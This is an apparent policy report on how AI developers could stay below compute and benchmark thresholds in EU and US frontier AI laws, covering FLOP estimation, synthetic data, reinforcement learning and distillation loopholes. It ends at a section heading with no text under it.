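# Gaming compute thresholds and benchmark-based triggers in frontier AI regulation

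## What triggers are, and what a developer gains by staying below one

Frontier AI regulation applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Most AI falls outside these laws. Each law has a trigger, a condition that brings a model or the company behind it under the law's duties. A model that meets the condition is called a covered model. Most triggers now in force are compute thresholds, which are met when a developer trains a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. Legislators and researchers have also proposed capability-based triggers, which depend on what a model can do when tested.

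Legislators are concerned about rare, large-scale harm. California's statute, for example, covers the risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the trigger has to use something measurable that tends to correlate with it. A developer games the trigger when it lowers the measured number without reducing the danger.

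### Training compute as a measure

Compute thresholds are set in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures how fast they are performed. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year, and a run of 10^25 about 1,000. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

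Developers build a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text or other data. Post-training then shapes what the model does. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers or finished tasks. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which gives the student much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. Inference compute is the arithmetic a finished model performs each time somebody runs it. Reasoning models use a great deal of it because they work through a problem at length before answering. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

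Legislators settled on training compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data. A capability test needs a finished or half-finished model, and by then the developer has spent the money and may already be using the model internally. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold also spares universities and small companies without naming them. An outsider can also check the figure, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler point out that the company renting out the chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets.

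Compute is connected with danger through scaling laws, the regular relationship that researchers have found between the compute used in pre-training and the model's loss, meaning its error in predicting data. More compute lowers the loss, lower loss tends to bring more ability, and some abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. The last two steps are less reliable than the first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. Either way, a compute figure roughly indicates a model's general level but is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

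### The laws, their duties and their penalties

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold ten times lower. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. On 29 September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which also has a compute threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

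The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect, define a frontier model in almost identical words. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to a law firm summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act closely follows the other two in its definitions and thresholds, according to another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

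The table's entries for California and New York come from the statutes, except California's penalty, which comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois entries come from law firms' summaries, chiefly Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU thresholds and duties come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), and the ceiling on EU fines comes from Article 101 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

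| Law | Compute trigger | Main duties | Penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative), for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation; summary of training data; copyright policy | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; full enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
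| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the developer can contest | All of the above, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; cybersecurity; reports of serious incidents | As above | As above |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
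| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely tracks California and New York | Close to California's and New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
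| US Executive Order 14110 (history) | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the government of training runs; reports on the security of model weights; results of adversarial tests | None since revocation | 30 October 2023 to January 2025 |

The EU's 10^23 threshold excludes specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, regardless of how much compute went into them. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The American state laws define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. New York's main penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no fine under that clause if it fails to.

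### What a developer saves by staying outside

Public figures for the cost of compliance are hard to find. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants a narrower legal definition of frontier AI, complains in its commentary *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) of a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, but gives no figure. So the saving has to be worked out from the duties themselves.

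In the United States, avoiding fines is the smallest part of what a developer gains by staying below a trigger. For a first violation, New York can fine a company with $500 million in revenue at most 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and one with $10 billion at most 0.01 percent. Fines for several violations can add up, but a company of that size is unlikely to redesign a training run to avoid them. The EU's maximum fine grows with revenue, and at 3 percent it would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited them from releasing any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that applied only to large developers. The 2026 amendment dropped that prohibition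 and lowered the fines, which removed much of the reason to stay outside New York's law.

In the states, a developer that stays below the threshold mainly avoids disclosure and the liability that comes with it. A large developer has to publish a framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Departing from that framework is itself a violation. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and, as a rule every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A materially false statement about any of this is another violation unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A company just below the threshold can keep all of this private, or publish a framework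 voluntarily and change it at will. New York also requires a privately held large developer to list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The state divides its regulator's running costs among the large developers, so each one pays more if fewer companies meet the threshold.

In the EU, the larger gain is control over the release. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of when it could reasonably foresee reaching it. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information, require risk reduction and order a model's recall. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has to produce only documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, unless the Commission designates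 the model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

A developer gains less from keeping a model below the threshold if it already has another model above it. Under the state laws, a large company with one covered model has already written its framework and, in Illinois, will soon be paying an auditor. Keeping a second model below 10^26 operations spares the company little more than that model's transparency report and risk assessments. A large company with no covered model yet gains the most, because it avoids all of these requirements.

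The developer must weigh these gains against the lost capability, which depends on how far the planned run exceeds the threshold. A run of 0.99 × 10^26 operations yields practically the same model as one of 1.01 × 10^26, but in the three states only the larger run brings duties. A company planning 1.1 × 10^26 operations can get under the line by cutting about a tenth of the run, while one planning 5 × 10^26 would have to cut four fifths. Few would accept a model that much weaker to avoid some publishing and an audit. Deliberate trimming, if it happens, is therefore most likely among developers whose plans already put them close to the line, or who can recover the lost capability by means the law does not count.

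The public also loses evidence about AI risks when a developer stays below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate such evidence for later policy, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California still has to make. The lost evidence includes any that would show whether the threshold is in the wrong place.

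### Goodhart's law, and how models end up outside

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Compute tracked capability reasonably well while developers chose their training runs for technical and commercial reasons, but legal duties tied to compute give them a new reason to choose differently. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicts "creative ways to account for" compute and compares the situation with American banking, where banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many customers responded by splitting large payments into several small ones, and Congress later made such splitting an offence in itself.

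The banking case shows why it helps to be exact about the conduct in question. Sometimes a developer breaks the rule outright by training a model above the threshold and reporting a lower figure, or nothing. Inspection and penalties are the remedy for that. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published after the SB 1047 veto, called this kind of cheating very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. That is a judgement about incentives, and fines of $1 million seem a weak deterrent for a company spending that much.

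In avoidance, by contrast, the developer tells the truth and complies with the text of the law. It may stop a training run just below the threshold, split one project into parts that each fall below it, train a student model on a large teacher model's outputs, or give the finished model more time to reason instead of training it further. Whether any of these works depends on how the law defines the compute count. Penalties don't apply to a developer that has complied, so the remedy is to redraft the definition.

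A model can also fall below a compute threshold without anyone trying to avoid it, because algorithms improve and the same ability takes less compute each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that put the gain for language models at the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months. Over three years that makes four doublings, or a factor of 16. A model that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order would need about 6 × 10^24 by late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Heim and Koessler call this an incremental progression of techniques and decline to count it as circumvention, which seems right. The developer has done nothing wrong, so auditors and anti-avoidance clauses won't help, and someone has to revise the threshold.

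Avoidance and ordinary progress can look the same from outside. Developers distil models because small models are cheap to run, and would do so even without a threshold. To show that a developer acted because of the law, a regulator would need internal documents, a suspicious cluster of models reported just under the threshold, or a change in practice that coincides with the law's start. The motive matters a good deal for deciding whether to punish someone or amend the statute, but it may hardly matter for public safety, since the uncovered model is equally capable in both cases.

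### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, so that regulators can see what is coming and companies spend enough on understanding their own models. Tests of dangerous capabilities and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Precautions may start at the threshold if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler grant that alternatives such as risk estimates, capability tests or "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) follow risk more closely, but these are much harder to measure, and a first filter has to work cheaply and early. The *Transformer* essay adds that without a filter, somebody would have to run expensive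 capability tests on every new model, including thousands of tests on models that foreseeably pose no danger, and that start-ups would suffer most.

The laws in the table broadly follow this design. The state statutes use the compute threshold to trigger reporting and let developers define in their own frameworks which capabilities require which safeguards. The EU goes further by requiring risk reduction above 10^25 FLOP, though it lets a developer contest the presumption.

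The best-known objection comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed number may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant difficulties but misdescribes the existing rules, which mostly use compute as a filter already. Their argument is stronger on that narrow point. If compute only determines who has to report and run tests, developers of harmless models above the threshold have to do some paperwork, and the later tests can clear their models.

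Her objection is stronger for the models a threshold misses. Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a less capable, and so less risky, model. But they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". Distillation and long reasoning at inference both weaken the link between training compute and capability, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that models with identical capabilities may now come under different rules. The capability test in the second stage can clear a model that crosses the threshold without being dangerous, but every method of gaming the threshold produces the opposite error, in which a dangerous model stays below it and the law requires no test.

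## Counting the operations used to train a model

Developers have to estimate how many operations go into a model, because no instrument records the number. They can work from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The arithmetic is simple either way, but deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers now also use text written by other models, huge numbers of practice attempts and a long series of experiments, and a developer close to a threshold has a reason to leave out as many of these operations as the rules allow.

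### Estimating from the model

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token and makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction and takes about twice as many operations. That makes 6 per parameter per token:

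training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Generating text without training on it needs no backward pass, so it takes 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the work a model does to relate each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent less than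 the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25. The error would be larger for a model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

### Estimating from the hardware

The other method starts from the computers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. For language models it usually lies between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them would take 26 days to complete the 9.0 × 10^24 run above. Somebody who assumed 30 percent utilisation for the same run would estimate 6.8 × 10^24 operations, while somebody who assumed 50 percent would estimate 1.1 × 10^25 and have to notify the Commission.

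*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives a hardware-based count of the operations used in each stage of training an Italian model. Pre-training took 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, running on average at 21 percent of the chips' peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, which gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Utilisation fell to 14 percent during training on long texts and to 8 percent in a later stage on selected data, and it stayed below 10 percent in post-training. The total for all stages was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Assuming 30 percent utilisation throughout would have given about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP for the same chip-hours, about 50 percent more.

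Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable variation. They cite earlier work that puts the largest gap at about a factor of 2. Differences of this size are tolerable for a threshold meant to separate models that differ tenfold, but the choice of method could decide whether the law applies to a model planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

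### Three definitions of what counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission will count training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They define training compute differently for each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

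California's definition is much shorter. Under SB 53, the count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute lists no exclusions and provides no method for estimating the count. The word "include" suggests that other items might count too, so a developer's lawyers and the Attorney General could interpret the definition quite differently.

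Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They chose to include computation by default because nobody can list future training techniques, and a definition based on today's techniques would need constant revision.

### Active parameters, precision and recomputation

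A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token. The European Commission gives the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, with total parameters, only for dense models. For other models, a developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which means counting only active parameters. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend using active parameters. SB 53 contains no formula, but its threshold is an amount of computing power used, which also suggests counting only active parameters, since idle experts use no computing power.

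Whether EngGPT2 exceeds the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold depends on whether active or total parameters are counted. The model has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 2.4 × 10^23. The hardware figure of 5.7 × 10^22 supports the lower count. Ciarfaglia and colleagues still classify their model as general-purpose, which they can do because the threshold is only indicative. Counting active parameters is accurate, but using only some parameters for each token lets a developer build a much larger model without raising the count.

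Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving it typically doubles the speed, so developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and, in some cases, to 8-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that uses the hardware method therefore has to enter the chip's peak speed for the format it trained in. If it trained in 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit speed, the result would be half the correct figure. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integer arithmetic would not exempt a model. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, and the guidelines have no rule for integers.

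That gap could become important if developers adopt extremely low-precision designs. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, which stores each parameter in a single bit, and suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16. The 9.0 × 10^24 run would then count as 2.4 × 10^23. But they derive 0.16 from the energy the operations consume, not their number, and the annex to the same study recommends counting all operations equally. A regulator therefore has good reason to reject the lower figure.

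Developers often save memory through recomputation, which means discarding some intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them would add one more forward pass, making 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. The European Commission does not count recomputation. SB 53 has no rule on it, but on a literal reading those operations are computing power used in the training run.

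Recomputation also affects how useful a hardware estimate is as a check. If a developer reads utilisation from the chips' own activity records, the estimate includes recomputed operations, which the developer must subtract. Developers commonly calculate utilisation instead from the number of tokens processed per second and the theoretical number of operations per token. This method excludes recomputation, but it also removes most of the estimate's independence, because the calculation reduces to tokens times operations per token, which is the model-based figure. An official who asks for both estimates should also ask how the developer measured utilisation.

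### Failed and exploratory runs

Before a large run, a developer trains many smaller models to test ideas. The European Commission excludes this compute when it improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", for example when research leads to a more efficient training technique. Erben and colleagues would also exclude discarded branches, arguing that these advance the field more than they advance any one model. SB 53 refers to the original training run, which suggests that earlier experiments don't count, though it doesn't explicitly exclude them.

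The exclusion gives developers a reason to label the first part of a real training run as an experiment. The Commission's rules partly prevent this, because if a run starts from existing parameters, the compute spent on those parameters counts. The rules are less clear about runs that go wrong. Suppose training becomes unstable in the sixth week and the developer returns to a copy saved in the fifth. The work up to that copy counts because it survives in the final model, but the guidelines have no example that covers the later work, which was discarded. It is also unclear how the rules treat a thousand trial runs when software, with no person involved, uses their results to choose the settings for the next run.

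### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes generating this data among the activities that count toward a model's training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a model on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible must count the forward passes used to generate it, including any data the developer discarded. If the developer generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count. The developer does not have to count the original training of the model that generated the samples. The next section examines whether that exclusion is defensible.

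Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by writers from that research group and Google DeepMind, estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. It also says that Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its published estimates of training compute. Anyone who uses those estimates to judge whether a model has crossed the EU threshold is therefore using a narrower count than the Commission's.

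SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Generating a dataset is hardly a "training run" or a modification of a model, so a developer can reasonably argue that the compute used to generate it doesn't count under the California law. The counterargument is that the law's list of which compute counts is not exhaustive, and that the model could not have trained as it did without the data.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that recital 111 supports including it. They argue that such a dataset remains useful for training other models, so making one resembles collecting human text. They also doubt that anyone could count this compute properly. For example, the well-known UltraFeedback dataset contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. A rule that covered data made in-house but not bought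 data would also treat two identical training runs differently.

These are good arguments that the operations used to generate data are hard to count, but they don't show that the data adds nothing to the model. Leaving those operations out would let a developer shift computation from training to generating better training data. The Commission's rule, as worded, applies regardless of who generated the data, which resolves the unequal treatment in principle, though a buyer may not know how much data the seller discarded.

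The exemption for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission created it because public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer can therefore publish a synthetic dataset and leave the compute used to generate it out of its count. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which limits the appeal, but a company that already releases its models and data openly would lose little.

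It is also unclear whether to count the operations of models that work on training data without writing it. Epoch AI describes developers using models to judge the quality of text, filter it, and build practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. The Commission's general rule seems broad enough to cover these uses, but none of its examples does. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing.

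### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many scored attempts, called rollouts, at each task. Generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. Because developers may train on only some of the rollouts, generating them can take as many operations as the training updates, or more.

The updates count under every definition discussed here, but it is less certain that the rollouts do. SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which would be an odd way to describe the updates alone. The European Commission's guidelines never mention rollouts, but a developer would have a weak case for leaving them out of its EU count, because rollouts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble synthetic data, which counts even when the samples are discarded.

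Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to show how far off such a count could be. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations. Under their test, the search counts because the program generated the games from its own current state and they would be much less useful to another model.

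The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which is a model that learns to grade answers, but has no express rule on the compute used to run one. For a grading model that stays fixed while the main model is trained, Erben and colleagues would also exclude the compute used to train the grader but would count the compute used to run it.

All this mattered less when pre-training made up nearly all of the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training, and could soon become the larger part. Erben and colleagues say that China's DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had shared detailed information about this kind of training, and that they could not give definitive guidance on it without more.

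### A worked example

Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example is a mixture-of-experts design, and all 100 billion are active parameters. Pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that a larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, generated 2 trillion of those tokens, and the developer kept the data private. Generating them took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the smaller model then generated 3 trillion tokens, at 2 operations per active parameter per token, and trained on 1 trillion, at 6. Generation and training each took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24.

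| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning updates | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and all reinforcement learning | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything | 1.18 × 10^25 | Yes |

On the reading above, the Commission's rules give the count in the last row. A developer stays below the threshold only by leaving out both the synthetic data and the rollouts. The count also depends heavily on how much generated data is discarded. If the developer had kept only one in ten of the tokens the larger model generated, generation alone would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than all of pre-training.

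All of these totals are well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But a run ten times as large would produce the same pattern around that threshold, and the developer could point out that California's statute has no rule on synthetic data.

### Margins of error

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The developer must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Some margin is unavoidable because the developer is supposed to make its first estimate before the main run begins. But this margin is wide enough to cover the full range in the example, since a developer could report 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.18 × 10^25 and still be within it. The guidelines ask for the developer's "best judgement", so choosing the low end on purpose would break the rule, but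 an official would need the developer's working papers to prove it.

Erben and colleagues would limit developers' discretion by making them report both a hardware-based and a model-based estimate. The legal figure would be an average of the two, but the main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower unless the two estimates are equal. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by the factor of 1.4 they give as typical, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24. Only the geometric mean would bring the model under the EU's systemic-risk duties, so a rule of this kind has to specify one average and use it consistently.

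They would also let a developer skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the authority asks for them. They reason that compute thresholds separate models by factors of ten, so a 20 percent difference hardly matters. This is fair for most models, but not for those whose developers might trim the count to stay below a threshold. In the example, with synthetic data excluded as they recommend, reinforcement learning makes up 12 percent of the total. The developer could leave it out of the count and report 9.0 × 10^24 from the model-based method. Even if the hardware-based estimate included the omitted operations and came to 1.02 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 9.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

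Erben and colleagues also note that no standard method exists for measuring compute across different designs and training techniques. Chip records can't separate two processes that share a chip, so a developer who wants to exclude some work from a hardware count may have to run it on separate machines. For that reason, they advise against rules that exclude particular techniques, though this advice is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's list of exclusions and with some of their own. They warn that each definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count.

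### Safety work in the count

A careless definition can also penalise developers for making a model safer. The 100-billion-parameter model has 10^24 FLOP left below the threshold after pre-training. If testing counted, generating 5 trillion tokens of test answers would use all of it, and a developer could stay below the threshold by testing less. The European Commission avoids this by excluding "purely diagnostic" work such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. SB 53 doesn't list testing as part of the count, and testing leaves the model unchanged, so it is probably excluded there too.

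Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters, so it counts under both. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting it, because safety training and capability training are often hard to tell apart and the same technique may serve both purposes. An exemption would also give developers a reason to describe ordinary reinforcement learning as safety work.

The lack of an exemption for safety training seems to give developers little reason to cut it. By the same study's rough estimate, all of Llama 3.1 405B's fine-tuning on example answers took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and safety would have been only part of that. Cutting safety training would therefore keep a model under the threshold only if the model was already extremely close to it. Safety methods that rely on long reinforcement learning could use far more compute, and counting that compute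 would discourage developers from using them.

If a developer trains its model on the transcripts of a red-teaming exercise, the exercise is no longer purely diagnostic, and under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, the compute used to generate those transcripts would count toward the training total.

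## Counting a model that was trained from another model

Under the European Commission's rules, a developer counts the operations a model uses to write training data but not those used to train that model. In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model, the uncounted operations can be a hundred times those of the student's own training run, so a very capable model can have a low count. California doesn't require developers to count the teacher's training either. New York passed a rule in 2025 to address this but repealed it before it took effect.

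### How distillation works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary pre-training looks only at the probability q(x) that the model gave to the token x that actually followed in the text, and the loss at that point is −log q(x). In distillation with full output probabilities, the teacher reads the same text and produces its own probabilities, p. The student then adjusts its parameters to reduce

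loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor prescribed" and continues with "penicillin". In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from this example only that "penicillin" can come next. A teacher model might assign a probability of 20 percent to "penicillin", 15 percent to "antibiotics", 10 percent to "rest" and almost zero to "gravel". A student model that trains on those probabilities learns in one step what it would otherwise need many sentences to learn.

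Distillation from text alone is simpler. The teacher answers many prompts, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text. Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it carries less information than the full probabilities would. But anyone who can use a chatbot can collect the text, while getting full probabilities usually requires access to the model itself. The answers can also include step-by-step explanations of a kind rare in ordinary writing.

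With either method, the student benefits from compute that went into the teacher. The scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe models that learn from raw data, and a student skips much of that work. Epoch AI identifies three sources of compute in a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Most policies count only the student's training, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. Distillation is common among leading developers. Meta, for example, distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models may quickly make compute thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

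### Two routes below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two ways a developer could get around a compute threshold by training one model from another. The developer could use a model below the threshold to teach a better one, instead of training a larger model that would exceed the threshold. Or it could train a teacher model far above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. The paper calls the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model and says the success of this second plan depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for models that a company uses only internally.

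Reusing a model below the threshold works only if the student outperforms its teacher, which ordinary distillation isn't designed to achieve. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two related techniques. In kickstarting, the student learns from a teacher at first but can later surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses previously trained reinforcement learning agents to train a new one quickly. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and finished with a score 42 percent higher. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. These results come from reinforcement learning agents, and the kickstarting teachers each specialised in one task, so the results are weak evidence about general-purpose language models.

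The unreleased teacher is the more serious problem, because the student only has to come reasonably close in capability to a model well above the threshold.

### Three counts for one student

Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters processes the same tokens to produce the probabilities the student is trained on. This requires only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, and adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

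| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training and teacher's forward passes | 9.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Running the teacher takes more than four times as much compute as training the student, but the total is still 2 percent below the EU threshold. It would cross the threshold at 10.3 trillion tokens. A similar change would not matter in the third row, because the teacher's training makes up 95 percent of that total.

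### What the EU and California count

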